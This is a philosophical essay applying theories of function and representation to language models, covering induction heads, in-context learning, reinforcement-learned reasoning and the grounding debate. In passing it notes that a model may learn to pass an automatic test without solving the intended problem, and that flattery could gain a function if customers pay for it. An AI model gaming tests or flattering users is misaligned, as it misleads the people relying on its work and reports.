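Brunet and colleagues were responding to a dispute over the ENCODE project's claim that 80.4% of the human genome consists of "functional elements". In 2020, Brzović and Šustar proposed a weak theory of function, which requires only that a trait contribute to the fitness of the organism and its ancestors. Brunet and colleagues restate this as requiring that selection maintain the trait for its effect, whatever the trait's origin. They contrast it with a strong theory, which also requires that selection built the trait for that effect.

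They reject the weak theory because it puts proteins like A and B in the same category as eyes. William Paley, who believed that God designed eyes for seeing, could have agreed that blindness harms an animal, so maintenance alone leaves out Darwin's explanation of how eyes arose. But they accept that medical researchers can often do without the history. An engineer who only wants to know what will break if she removes part of a network can often do without it too.

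### Applying the theories to the test cases

These are the verdicts for the four main cases, with the weak theory in Brunet and colleagues' wording unless the table indicates otherwise.

| Capability | Strong theory | Modern-history theory | Weak theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying repeated text | Has a function | Has a function if recent training still favoured copying | Has a function if training maintained copying |
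| Learning a new label mapping from examples | Has a function only if training built the ability for this | Has a function if recent training rewarded this | Has a function if training maintained this, even if it began as a by-product |
| Algorithmic ability using untrained middle layers | The trained outer parts have functions, the middle layers do not | Same as the strong theory | The middle layers have a function only if contributing is enough without selection |
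| Step-by-step reasoning after reinforcement learning | Predicting text, plus reaching correct answers for the parts that reinforcement learning built | Reaching correct answers | Reaching correct answers |

The experiments in which copying was no longer rewarded suggest that training produced this ability because of its effect, so all three theories give it a function at the end of pretraining. After release, however, the model's weights no longer change. Brunet and colleagues call a trait that selection once favoured but no longer does a "relic". Taken literally, this would make every ability of a released model a relic, which would be odd, since none of them has had a chance to decay. Schwartz's amendment avoids the problem, because under it a trait that cannot vary keeps its function while it remains useful. Another solution is to measure time in training steps, so that "recent" means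 the last stages of training, however long ago they took place.

Functions can change during training. Many function-vector heads seem to have started as induction heads. If training turned a head from copying to carrying information about the task, then on the modern-history theory it no longer has the function of copying. Its failure to copy would not be a malfunction, just as a penguin's failure to fly is not.

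Under the strong theory, we can't yet say whether the ability to learn a new label mapping has a function, because it is unclear whether pretraining rewarded it. Under the modern-history theory, the ability has a function if developers later train the model directly on prompts that introduce new mappings, regardless of how the ability began. An ability can also lose its function under this theory while it still works. For example, in the small networks where in-context learning faded, training already favoured stored labels while the networks could still learn from context.

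Zhong and Andreas's networks show that the two wordings of the weak theory are not equivalent. The untrained middle layers contributed to correct additions, which is enough for them to have a function by Brzović and Šustar's wording. But Zhong and Andreas had frozen these layers, so training could not repair or discard them, and by Brunet and colleagues' wording they have no function. With the layers unfrozen, further training would have tended to reverse harmful changes to them. It would then have maintained calculations that it had not built, which Brunet and colleagues call preaptation.

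Reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers changed what counts as success in step-by-step reasoning. A base model may reproduce a common mistake in a worked solution because its training text often contains that mistake. If the text really does continue this way, the model has predicted it correctly. After reinforcement learning, the same solution counts as a failure. Venhoff and colleagues argue that this later training mainly taught the model when to use steps it could already take. If so, then on the strong theory the timing of the steps has the function of reaching correct answers, while the steps themselves keep their older function of predicting text.

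### Copying, learning from context or predicting tokens

The table describes each ability in one way, but the same mechanism often fits several descriptions. Philosophers' usual example is a frog that shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, which feeds the frog because such things are often flies. The frog's detector could be described as selected for finding small dark things, flies or food. Jerry Fodor supposed that in the frog's surroundings all flies, and only flies, are small, dark and moving. He argued that the frog's history then cannot determine whether the detector was selected for finding flies or for finding small, dark, moving things.

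A trait's function can also be described in several ways because one effect leads to another. In an example of Neander's, a new form of haemoglobin helps antelopes take up more oxygen. They can therefore live on higher ground, where better pasture makes them healthier and helps them have more offspring. Each of these effects helped the new haemoglobin to spread, so each could be part of its function.

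Millikan interprets the signal from the frog's detector by looking at what uses it. The signal controls the tongue, whose function is to feed the frog, and the tongue does this in the usual way only when there is food. The signal therefore means that food is present, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Neander looks instead at what the detector responds to. The frog's visual system cannot sense nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. On her theory, the signal means that something small, dark and moving is present, so snapping at a pellet is not a mistake. But if a frog with brain damage tries to catch an experimenter's hand, its detector has malfunctioned.

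The same question arises when an induction head favours "Dursley" after "Mrs", as in the *Harry Potter* passage, but the text continues with "Potter". On Neander's account, the head performed its function, because it can only respond to earlier text and it correctly found what had followed "Mrs" there. On Millikan's account, its signal was wrong, because the rest of the network uses the signal to predict the next token, which was "Potter".

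To separate such descriptions, David Papineau argues that a part's specific function is its most immediate effect, at the lowest level of analysis where we still treat the part as a single unit. For an induction head that effect is copying, and for the whole network it is predicting the next token. The two descriptions then do not compete, because copying is a means to predicting. "Predicting tokens" is also too general to distinguish one head from another. Everything that pretraining built because it lowered the loss helps with prediction, just as every organ that selection built helps an animal survive and reproduce.

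"Learning from context" is a different kind of description, because it names a wider class of things that the mechanism might do rather than a further effect of copying. A head that copies after exact matches may also match passages that are only similar, as some of the heads that Olsson and colleagues examined did. It has the wider function only if those wider matches also helped explain why training strengthened it. Fodor's problem is less serious here than for the frog, because researchers can train one network on texts where only exact repetition helps and another on texts where resemblance helps too, then compare the heads that develop.

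Some philosophers accept that a frog's signal has no single precise meaning. Bergman compares this to vagueness and argues that it does little harm. That may be a reasonable view of an attention head that training rewarded almost equally for exact and approximate matches. But this doesn't mean the head has the function of learning any new mapping, since its training may never have included one.

### Functions for things that never existed before

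An octopus on a tiled floor may produce a camouflage pattern that no octopus has produced before. Selection cannot have favoured this pattern, but the pattern seems to have the function of hiding the octopus. Millikan explains this with what she calls derived functions. Selection favoured the octopus's skin mechanisms for producing patterns that match the surroundings, so that is their direct function. Each pattern they produce derives its own function from this one. The new pattern's derived function is to hide the octopus against these tiles, and it fails to perform that function if it stands out.

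A network's answer to a new sum can inherit a function in the same way. If training built a mechanism that adds whatever numbers the network receives, its answer to a sum that never occurred in training has the function of giving the right total. A wrong answer is a mistake, even though training never rewarded the right one for that sum. Likewise, if training favoured a general ability to combine skills, a text that combines irony with tax law can inherit a function from that ability.

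While a model processes the restaurant prompt, some of its internal activity may represent the temporary rule "red for praise, blue for complaints". If training built the mechanism that produces this activity to find and apply whatever rule a text introduces, the temporary rule inherits the function of producing "red" for the new compliment. Answering "blue" would then be an error by a standard that did not exist before the prompt.

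However, the rule cannot inherit a wider function than the mechanism has. If training favoured the mechanism only for recognising familiar tasks, and it happens to work for unfamiliar labels too, the new rule inherits no function. Similarly, the octopus's skin has the function of matching the sea floor, so a pattern that happens to look like a face to a diver does not have the function of looking like a face. The theory of derived functions therefore explains how a new rule could have a function, but we still need to know whether pretraining rewarded learning such rules.

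The answer must also come from the right mechanism. The model that Şahin and colleagues trained may have got some sentiment labels right just by avoiding repetition. Those answers would inherit no function from a mechanism for learning labels, because that mechanism would not have produced them.

The user's intention does not determine the mechanism's function either. The three labelled reviews fit the intended rule about praise and complaints, but they also fit "red for the staff, blue for everything else", which would make the compliment about the bread "blue". The octopus's mechanisms respond to the floor it is on, even if a photographer wanted it to match a different one. Similarly, a mechanism that training favoured for continuing texts accurately has the function of applying whichever rule such texts usually follow. The user's intention matters only if later training also favoured the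 mechanism for working out what users want.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) make the bolder claim that during in-context learning, a prompt might itself select patterns of activity for solving its task. These patterns would have functions of their own rather than inherited ones. The claim assumes that large models carry out something like gradient descent while processing a sequence, and the paper cites work by von Oswald and colleagues in which small transformers learned to do this. Functions derived from training are a safer basis, because they depend only on why training produced the mechanism and not on how it computes, which is disputed.

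### How internal states could be about the world

Philosophers developed these theories partly to explain how a thought can be about something outside the head, and how it can be wrong. Suppose a small fox makes Joan think that there is a cat. If her thought has the function of registering cats, she is mistaken. But if a thought meant whatever caused it, hers would mean "a cat or a small fox", and she would not be mistaken. When a language model makes a false statement, the same question arises of whether the model has misrepresented something or has only produced text that a reader interprets as false.

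Before we can call the statement the model's own mistake, we need to know whether anything inside a model trained only on text can be about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem, after the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a model computes with. They argue that an internal state can be about something if it carries information about that thing and selection has given it the function of doing so.

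They think the first condition is fairly easy to meet. A model has no direct contact with the things it describes, but people wrote its training text while dealing with the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, but they can think about it because others have told them about it.

For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on preference training. In their simplified example, judges always prefer the more truthful of two responses. The training therefore favours internal states that help the model give true answers, and these states acquire the function of tracking the facts. They can have this function even if the model is unreliable. When the model states a falsehood, the internal state that produced it may have failed at its function, as Joe's gland did.

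Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pretraining. The immediate function of a pretrained model is to predict text, but they argue that training can also favour states that track the situation a text describes. The same situation can be described in many ways, so tracking it takes less storage than memorising every description. Their best example is the network trained on Othello moves. When researchers changed its internal record of a square from "yours" to "mine", its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. They limit this argument to a few domains because most text lacks Othello's exact rules and fixed set of pieces.

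Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that on several leading theories of representation, the internal activity of language models refers to objects and can be true or false. Part of their evidence is that researchers have read information about the world from that activity. They also discuss models' ability to reason about the world and theories on which a representation must share the structure of what it represents, so their case is not limited to selection. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) is more cautious about shared structure. It argues that a model must also use that structure in a way that explains its success at a task. Whether text-based models do this remains an open empirical question.

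Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, accepts that indirect contact with the world can be enough for a model's states to be about something, but he doubts that preference training can determine whether they are. He finds it odd that "a relatively marginal procedure" should settle this when pretraining accounts for most of what the model can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that meaning and impressive performance are separate questions, since even a simple organism can have internal states with meaning.

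Their reply is right that a small change to a network can give it a new standard of success. But it has the awkward consequence that a base model and a lightly fine-tuned version could answer almost every question identically, even though one is making factual errors and the other is only predicting text. Grindrod also looks for the meaning of a model's outputs in the language they belong to rather than in the model's internal states. On this approach, a model's sentence about Paris can be false even if nothing inside the model represents Paris.

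### Truth and approval

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, raises a more specific objection to the argument from training. The paper concludes that the internal states of pretrained models represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe. If so, the states were never selected for tracking the facts. The paper adds that a system may not need states about the world to understand it.

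Another example, from Paul Pietroski, shows why this distinction matters. He imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu, some of which inherit a mutation that makes them respond to red. Kimu with the mutation like seeing red, so every morning they climb a hill to look for red things. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation for this reason alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan accepts that the brain state means "no snorf here". Pietroski finds this implausible, because these kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. On Neander's theory, the state means red.

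A fine-tuned model could be in a similar position. It responds to patterns in text, and training rewards it for answers that people approve of, which are often true. Sober's method of separating two traits that occur together can help show whether training selects for approval or truth. Suppose a rater believes a popular myth. Training would have gone exactly as before if the fact had been different but the rater's judgement had stayed the same, whereas a different judgement would have changed it. So this training selects for the rater's approval, and it favours true answers only when the rater happens to approve of them.

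If the rater looks up the answer first, a different fact would have led to a different judgement, so the truth of the answer helps explain its reward. The ICML objection therefore works best against training in which raters judge from memory, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's example works best when raters check. Researchers could separate the two cases by training one model on checked answers and another on common beliefs, using questions where the common belief is wrong.

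In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2023) objects even to the cases where raters check the model's outputs. He accepts that training selects among internal states, but argues that it selects them for producing adequate language. A frog whose prey detector fails goes hungry, so the animal that represents the world also bears the consequences of error. In preference training, the raters are in contact with the world and the model receives only their judgements. He concludes that the model's connection to the world is borrowed from the raters.

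Borrowed standards of success are common, so they cannot be the whole problem. A guide dog learns to stop at kerbs partly because its trainer rewards it, but its perception of a kerb is still about the kerb. But the dog can see the kerb, and Cojocariu also objects that a language model has no such contact with the things it describes. He imagines settlers on Mars whose model, trained on Earth, still advises them to step outside for fresh air. The settlers' use of "outside" changes as soon as they live in lethal surroundings, but the model's use doesn't change until it learns from new text.

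The example shows that the model's information is out of date, not that it is about nothing. A settler who had slept through the journey might give the same advice, and we would say she was wrong about Mars. Cojocariu would reply that the settler, unlike the model, had learned about the outdoors by going there. But this disagreement is about what kind of causal contact a representation requires, not about whether training can give internal states functions.

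Task rewards don't require people to judge individual answers. If training rewards a model only when a program it writes passes an automatic test, the reward depends on what the program does rather than on whether a reader finds it convincing. People still choose the tests, and a model may learn to pass a test without solving the intended problem. But the case for saying that an internal state is about programs would be stronger if training favoured it because it predicted how programs behave than if training favoured it because it pleased raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about robots trained to achieve physical goals. By contrast, connecting a language model to a robot's body without changing the model's weights adds no such function.

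### Identical networks with different histories

Donald Davidson imagined that particles collide by chance and form an exact replica of him, called Swampman. Swampman has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. On selected-effects theories, its heart therefore has no function and its thoughts are neither true nor false, even though Davidson's friends would notice nothing unusual. Many people take this as a reason to reject the theories. Millikan and Neander reply that our intuitions about such a strange case may be wrong, just as people before modern chemistry could wrongly imagine water without hydrogen and oxygen.

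Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the example to language models. They imagine a newly initialised model whose random weights happen to match those of a fully trained one exactly. It would answer every question identically, but they accept that its states would not be about anything and that none of its answers would be objectively correct or incorrect. They add that even a little training afterwards would begin to give it functions. An ordinary copy of a trained model is different because its weights result from the original training.

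In a second version of the example, pretraining alone happens to give one model the same weights that another acquired through pretraining and preference training. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the first model would have whatever functions pretraining can confer, but not those that depend on preferences.

Nobody will find a whole language model with the right weights by chance, but Zhong and Andreas found useful calculations in random middle layers. Suppose one of their networks and a fully trained network both add correctly until a hardware fault damages their middle layers. On the strong theory, the trained layers malfunction while the random ones merely stop being useful, a distinction that wouldn't help an engineer get the networks to add again.

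## Theories that assign functions without a selection history

Several philosophers think that a part's function is what it contributes, or would contribute, to something larger, whatever the part's history. For example, an engineer who has to repair a network that adds numbers needs to know what each part contributes to adding, however it came to do so. For some of these philosophers, the larger thing can be any ability that a researcher wants to explain. Others require it to be an organism's survival, a system that keeps itself going, or a purpose that people have.

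Selected-effects theories allow for malfunction, distinguish functions from accidental effects, and help explain why a trait exists. A theory that leaves out selection must do these things in some other way, or its proponents must explain why it doesn't do them.

### Contributing to an ability

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that stating a trait's function doesn't explain why the trait is there. Most earlier philosophers who wrote about functions had assumed that it does. He argued that the need to circulate blood doesn't explain why animals have hearts rather than some other pump, since surgeons can keep blood moving with artificial ones. He added that one can work out a building's height from the length of its shadow, even though the shadow doesn't explain why the building is that tall.

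Cummins allowed that a thing's function can explain why it is there if people put it there deliberately. A sundial has a pointer because somebody believed it would cast a useful shadow. But suppose a stone fell from a ruined building and stuck in a mosaic, and villagers have told the time by its shadow for centuries. The stone functions as a sundial's pointer, but its shadow doesn't explain how it got there.

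What functions do explain, on Cummins's theory, is how a system manages to do something. A researcher breaks a difficult ability down into simpler abilities of the parts, and each part's function is its contribution in that analysis. Slightly simplified, his definition is:

> The function of part x in system s is to do F, relative to an analysis of how s does G, if x can do F in s and the analysis correctly explains s's ability to do G partly by x's ability to do F.

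A worker's function on an assembly line, for example, is whichever of her abilities helps explain how the line makes its product. If the line makes two products, she may have a different function for each.

Similarly, relative to a model's ability to complete "Dursleys" by copying, the function of the head in the earlier layer is to record the previous token at each position, and the functions of the induction head are to match and retrieve. The induction head may have another function relative to translation, if it also helps the model find the next word to translate.

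Carl Craver developed a mechanistic version of the theory in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy* (2001). In his version, stating a part's function means describing its place in a mechanism, including when and where it acts and what it acts on. An induction head by itself moves information from one position to another, as every attention head does. We can look down a level to describe how its queries and keys produce attention scores. But we have to look up a level, to the circuit that includes the earlier head, to say that it retrieves what followed the current token the last time that token appeared.

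Researchers often test functional analyses by removing a part, but this can mislead them. In an example from Cummins, a person can manage without a left kidney because the right one removes enough waste from the blood, yet removing waste is still the left kidney's function. Suppose two induction heads can each raise the probability of a repeated token from 0.01 to 0.60, and together they raise it to 0.62. Removing either head increases the loss on that token by only 0.03 nats, while removing both increases it by 4.1. An experimenter who removed heads one at a time might conclude that neither helps the model copy.

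On Cummins's account, all four test cases have functions, but always relative to something larger. A whole organism has a function only if it belongs to a containing system, such as a hive. A model's ability to copy has a function only relative to something it helps the model do, such as predicting a document full of names. Learning a new label mapping has a function relative to sorting reviews, whether or not pretraining rewarded it. The untrained middle layers of Zhong and Andreas's networks have the same kind of functions as trained ones, because their history doesn't matter.

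Cummins gives an example from cooking that fits step-by-step reasoning. Someone who cannot cook may still bake a cake by following a recipe whose steps need no special skill. Stirring might keep the mixture from sticking to the pot in one recipe and do something else in another. Similarly, a line of reasoning that checks an earlier sum can have the function of catching errors, relative to the model's ability to solve the problem. It has this function both in a base model that rarely checks its sums and in a model trained by reinforcement learning to check them often.

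### Failure and choice of ability

Cummins's permissive definition of function leaves no room for malfunction. It requires that a part whose function is to pump be able to pump. An induction head with scrambled weights can't copy, so by this definition it has lost its function and is not malfunctioning. As Garson notes in *Function and Teleology*, medicine relies on the idea that parts can fail at their functions. One of his examples is the kidney in the disease glomerulonephritis.

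Millikan (2002), in *Biofunctions*, accepts Cummins's notion of function as legitimate but thinks people easily confuse it with design. Clouds have a role in the cycle that refills lakes, but they don't malfunction when it doesn't rain. A washing machine seems different because its circuit diagram shows how its makers meant it to work on a level floor, at about 110 volts, with clothes that aren't soaked in tar. The machine itself doesn't determine which of these conditions matter, or whether we should explain its ability to clean clothes or to rattle the dishes in the cupboard.

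The facts about a language model also don't determine which prompts are relevant to how it works. One researcher may exclude prompts made of random characters as irrelevant, while another may be studying exactly those prompts. If the first researcher says that the model "breaks down" on them, she is probably judging it by what its developers wanted.

The choice of ability also determines which effects count as accidental. If a researcher is explaining how a model predicts text, wrongly expecting "Dursley" after "Mrs" in the *Harry Potter* passage is a side effect of copying. But a researcher who wants to explain the error can correctly say that the induction head's function is to favour "Dursley".

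Cummins's standard excludes trivial functions, though only as a matter of degree. For example, each part of the circulatory system makes a noise, and together the parts produce the characteristic noise of the whole. Explaining the noise this way hardly counts as functional analysis, because the parts' abilities are as sophisticated as the ability they explain and of the same kind, and their organisation explains little. The standard does not exclude unwanted functions, however. The analysis of the "Dursley" error is as good as the analysis of successful copying, because the mechanism is the same.

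Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, think this makes the approach too permissive. They point out that even a hurricane seems to have the required kind of organisation, though nobody assigns functions to its parts. They report Craver's reply that the choice of the right ability depends on "background assumptions" from outside the theory. This is no great drawback for someone studying a particular circuit, because she has already chosen what to explain.

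Cummins's definition of "function" is separate from his claim that what a part of an organism does can't help explain its presence, and that claim seems to go too far. Millikan replies that a trait selected for its effect must have made a difference to whether some ancestors survived or reproduced, so the effect is one cause of the trait's presence today. Cummins also remarked that even a tool is there because of what its designer believed it would do, not because of what it actually does. Gradient training differs because the loss depends on what the network actually outputs. Copying can therefore be one cause of the copying mechanism's survival in training, even for someone who prefers Cummins's definition.

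### Propensities to survive

Bigelow and Pargetter tried to explain functions without making them depend on the researcher's choice or on history. In *Functions* (Bigelow and Pargetter 1987), they object that on theories like Cummins's, a kidney has a different function for an anatomist than for a chef. People's interest in rainbows doesn't make producing them the function of mist. They also object that if the theory of natural selection turned out to be false, selected-effects theories would imply that hearts never had functions.

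Their own proposal, which Mossio and colleagues quote, is that a trait has a function when it "confers a survival-enhancing propensity on the creature that possesses it". The propensity must exist in the creature's natural habitat, but the creature need never exercise it. A bee's sting has a function, for example, even though most bees never use theirs. A useful new trait also has its function from the start, so biologists can say that it spread because of its function.

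A trained model isn't alive, so something would have to replace survival. One candidate is low training loss, with the training text as the natural habitat. Copying would then have a function as soon as it improved predictions, and so would untrained middle layers that helped with addition. The ability to learn a new label mapping would also have a function if it improved predictions on the training text, even if that improvement had played no part in producing the ability. In reinforcement learning, reward would replace low loss, and reasoning would have the function of reaching correct answers. But developers stop calculating loss and reward once they release the model, and it is unclear why its parts should still have functions that depend on either.

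The other candidate is continued use, where a model "survives" if its developer keeps running it and its habitat is whatever users type. An ability to learn new labels then has a function if customers value it, regardless of what pretraining rewarded, and reasoning probably has one too. But if people are more willing to pay for a model that flatters them, flattery also has a function. A function in this sense need not serve the user, just as a tapeworm's hooks have a function that does nothing for the host.

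Mossio and colleagues repeat Peter McLaughlin's objection that, for almost any effect of a trait, we can imagine a situation in the creature's habitat where that effect would help it survive. The trait then has some small propensity to help through each of these effects, so the theory gives it an endless list of functions. The problem is worse for a chatbot, whose habitat includes almost any text a person might write. Slipping French words into English answers, for example, would please somebody. We could count only effects that help often enough, but the theory offers no obvious threshold.

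Malfunction also remains difficult, since a scrambled induction head doesn't enhance anything's survival. *A Modal Theory of Function* (Nanay 2010) offers a possible solution. It bases a trait's function on what would help if the trait did it, so a heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. The scrambled head then counts as malfunctioning, because copying would help the network. However, the head beside it, which has never copied, might also help if it began to copy. Unless we limit which possibilities count, that head is malfunctioning too. Nanay accepts that a trait's function can depend on what researchers are trying to explain. In a study of what keeps the eye moist, for instance, keeping it moist is the eyelid's function. But this brings back some of the dependence on researchers' interests that Bigelow and Pargetter wanted to remove.

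Mitchell, in *Function, Fitness and Disposition*, objects that the forward-looking account does not address the explanatory problem that selected-effects theories were meant to solve. The objection seems right for models. Even if copying makes a company more likely to keep a model in service, we still don't know how the ability got into the weights.

### Whether a model maintains itself

Mossio and colleagues aim to explain why a part exists by what it does now, without appeal to ancestors. They start from simple physical systems that maintain themselves, such as a candle flame. Its heat vaporises wax and draws in oxygen, so the flame maintains the conditions it needs to keep burning. In that sense it exists partly because of what it does. But everything in the flame contributes to one result, so its parts don't have different functions.

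A living cell produces distinct structures that contribute in different ways. Its membrane keeps chemicals concentrated, and its DNA serves as a template for proteins, which decay quickly and need replacing. On the organisational account, a trait has a function if three conditions hold:

1. The trait helps to maintain the system.
2. The system produces and maintains the trait.
3. The system contains different structures that contribute in different ways.

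A heart meets all three conditions. Oxygen also helps maintain the body, but the body doesn't produce it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful but don't assign it a function. A heart that no longer pumps adequately is dysfunctional because it fails the first condition but still meets the other two. They judge a heart by how the bodies of that class of organism maintain themselves, not by which hearts selection favoured in the past. A trait that has become useless no longer has a function.

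A finished language model doesn't fit this description. Its weights are numbers in a file, and predicting a name correctly does nothing to preserve them. During training, copying lowers the loss, and the training program keeps the weights that make copying possible. But the program normally runs for its scheduled number of steps whether or not the network learns to copy, so copying doesn't keep training going the way a heart keeps alive the body that maintains it.

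A company and its model together make a better candidate. The company stores the model and maintains the servers, and customers who pay for what the model does keep both the company and the servers going. Mossio and colleagues allow for wider systems of this kind. The heart's main function is to pump, but its sound may have a secondary function if doctors use it in diagnoses that help keep people and their hearts alive. By the same reasoning, copying, learning new labels and step-by-step reasoning could each have a function within the business. So could the untrained middle layers of a commercial adding network, because the company produced them and keeps them running.

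However, these functions depend on the business. A person can download a model and leave it on a disk for years with no organisation to maintain it. Mossio and colleagues suggest that artifacts may differ from organs in that they last without upkeep from the self-maintaining system that made them, though they leave a full account of artifacts for later work. The same copying mechanism might then have a function on the company's servers but none on the disk. The payments also explain only why the company continues to offer the model, since its ability to copy comes from the training run.

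Reproductive organs pose a further problem because they don't keep the animal itself alive. Mossio and colleagues suggest that these organs help to maintain a larger system spanning many generations, but admit that they have no developed theory of such systems. If a company uses a model to write training examples for its successor, this ability helps to maintain the line of models but may hasten the older model's retirement.

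### Content without history

Some philosophers also want to use functions without a selection history to explain how internal states can be about the world. The idea appeals to them largely because Swampman, an accidental replica of a person, could then have thoughts. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that these theories all depend on what a system would do under certain conditions, and that they therefore face a dilemma about which conditions to assume. On Timothy Schroeder's theory, for example, a state in a toad's brain represents prey only if the system that produces it would correct the state whenever it failed to match the presence of prey.

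If the content of an organism's states depends on the conditions it is actually in, those states lose their content too easily. A blindfold stops the visual system from correcting its states, but people in blindfolds can still imagine or hallucinate things. Nanay's theory has a similar problem. He holds that the states that guide actions depend on their potential contribution to fitness. An animal that lives in a highly sheltered environment and whose breeding people control may be unable to do anything that increases its fitness. It would then have no action-guiding states and, on Nanay's view of action, could not act at all.

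The alternative is to assume standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because we judge solubility by what would happen without the film. But eyes work properly only with enough light, intact nerves and suitable muscles, and the theory needs a reason to count these conditions as standard. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible answer is that they are the conditions in which everything works as designed. Since "design" here refers to past selection, the theory is historical after all.

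Suppose a language model has an internal state that carries the information that Paris is the capital of France, and later layers use that state to answer questions. A user then tells the model to answer everything with "no comment". If the state's content depends on how it is used in actual conditions, the state may stop being about Paris until the user withdraws the instruction. If the content depends on how the state is used in standard conditions, we have to decide which prompts are standard. One natural choice is text like the training data, but that would again make the content depend on history.

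Hundertmark thinks it is more promising to base functions on what things of a type do, as Gualtiero Piccinini does, but Nanay doubts that anyone can define types of traits without circularity. Defining types may be easier for released models than for animals, because a model can have thousands of exact copies. If one copy runs on faulty hardware, we can judge its states by what the same states do in the intact copies. The comparison doesn't help if every copy has the same defect, and we would still need to choose the prompts on which to compare them.

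### Spoons, sundials and use plans

Language models are artifacts, so people's purposes could supply the standards that are hard to derive from these biological theories. Cummins set purposes aside because most things that scientists analyse either have no designer or, like complex computers, may work differently from how their designers intended.

In *Why Is a Wing Like a Spoon?* (1998), Beth Preston argued that organisms and artifacts both have two kinds of function. An artifact's proper function is what earlier things of its type did that led makers to keep reproducing them. Its system function is its present role, in Cummins's sense. A spoon's proper function is to carry food to the mouth, and it also has a system function when someone uses it to lever the lid off a tin. A system function can become a proper function if makers start to reproduce the object because of the new use. Learning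 from examples may have become a proper function of AI models in this way when developers began to test and train models for it.

Millikan also accepts both kinds of function, and she says that exaptations and biologically useful spandrels have Cummins functions. But she complains that writers on these subjects, including Preston, have overlooked or misunderstood derived functions. On her theory, human purposes have functions, and an object that people make for a purpose can derive its function from that purpose. The first corkscrew could therefore have a function before anyone copied it, whereas Preston requires a history of reproduction. Similarly, the first model that developers deliberately trained to learn from prompts would have that function immediately on Millikan's theory, but on Preston's only after others had reproduced the design because it worked.

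In *Technical Functions* (2010), Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas base artifact functions on use plans. A use plan is a series of actions with an object that leads to a goal. Roughly, the object's function is the ability that makes the plan work. The people who devised the plan must have chosen the object for that ability, had good reasons to believe the object has it, and passed the plan on. A well-supported belief can be false, so a drill with a hidden fault still has the function of drilling and can malfunction.

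The theory fits the restaurant prompt well. The plan is to write three labelled reviews, add a new one and read the word the model produces next. Once somebody has tested this plan and passed it on, the model's ability to learn the mapping has a function, even if that ability is a by-product of pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning gets a function in the same way. The theory fits the parts of a network less well. The developers who released GPT-2 in 2019 could not have chosen its induction heads for copying, because researchers had not yet described induction heads.

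In *Do Opaque Algorithms Have Functions?* (2024), Hurshman argued that the components of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work. This account of his argument comes from a 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*.

Older crafts give some reason to doubt that makers need such beliefs. Bigelow and Pargetter describe toolmakers who copy a successful hammer as exactly as they can. Its shape balances it, though the makers may know only that such hammers are good for hitting nails. The shape has the function of balancing the hammer even though nobody planned it. A history of copying could supply that function here, but the 2026 abstract proposes a way to assign functions without such a history.

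### Deployment functions

The abstract defines a deployment function in two stages. A whole AI system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A component has the deployment function of doing F if doing F contributes to the system's deployment function, even if the engineers don't know that the component exists.

Ancient Roman concrete is the main example. It lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have known about these structures, but they wanted concrete that withstood the sea. According to the abstract, the minerals therefore had the function of forming the plates. Similarly, if a company deploys a model to summarise contracts, the model's induction heads have the function of copying the parties' names correctly, even if nobody at the company knows about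 induction heads.

On this account, whether the traits in the test cases have functions depends on what people do with the model. Learning a new label mapping has a function once someone uses the model to sort reviews in this way. In an adding network that people use, the untrained middle layers have functions just as trained ones do. Step-by-step reasoning has the function of reaching correct answers even in a base model, if people use it to solve problems.

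Deployment functions can also differ from derived functions. If people sorted texts with the model that Şahin and colleagues trained, and its tendency to avoid repetition produced the right labels, that tendency would have a deployment function, even though training had not built it for that purpose.

The abstract claims two advantages over Cummins's theory, both based on the idea that a deployed system is supposed to do something. The first is that a component counts as malfunctioning when it fails to make its characteristic contribution. The second is that a component counts as misrepresenting the world when it fails to carry information it has the function of carrying. The abstract also claims an advantage over selected-effects theories. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, usually want to predict failures and improve how a model performs in its present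 uses. How a component helped reduce the training loss may have little to do with that.

The claim about malfunction needs more support. The definition gives a component a function if it contributes to the system's purpose, and a scrambled induction head contributes nothing. To say that the head fails at its function, we must determine which contribution is "characteristic" of it. We could use what it did before the damage, or what the same head does in intact copies of the model. The first depends on history, though only recent history, and the second depends on types. Hundertmark's dilemma therefore seems to return for components, even if people's purposes settle what the whole system should do.

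Deployment functions also make the content of internal states depend on events outside the model. Suppose one company uses a model to answer factual questions and another uses an exact copy to write alternative history. If both copies write that Napoleon won at Waterloo, the same internal state may misrepresent the facts in the first copy and perform its function in the second. This seems acceptable if the state is more like a word on a page than a belief. People who think that some models have beliefs of their own will probably find it less acceptable.

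Bigelow and Pargetter worried that theories that base functions on people's intentions might be circular, since an intention already represents a goal and philosophers may want to use functions to explain representation. The deployment account avoids this circularity if human thoughts get their content in some other way, such as from natural selection and learning. When one AI system deploys another, the first system's purposes would have to come from its own deployment by people, or from some source that the account doesn't describe.

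A deployment function does not explain why a component is in the network. At most, a model's usefulness explains why people keep running it. An advocate of deployment functions can reply, as Cummins would, that the training history already explains the component's presence and that a theory of function does not have to.

### Undiscovered and unwanted abilities

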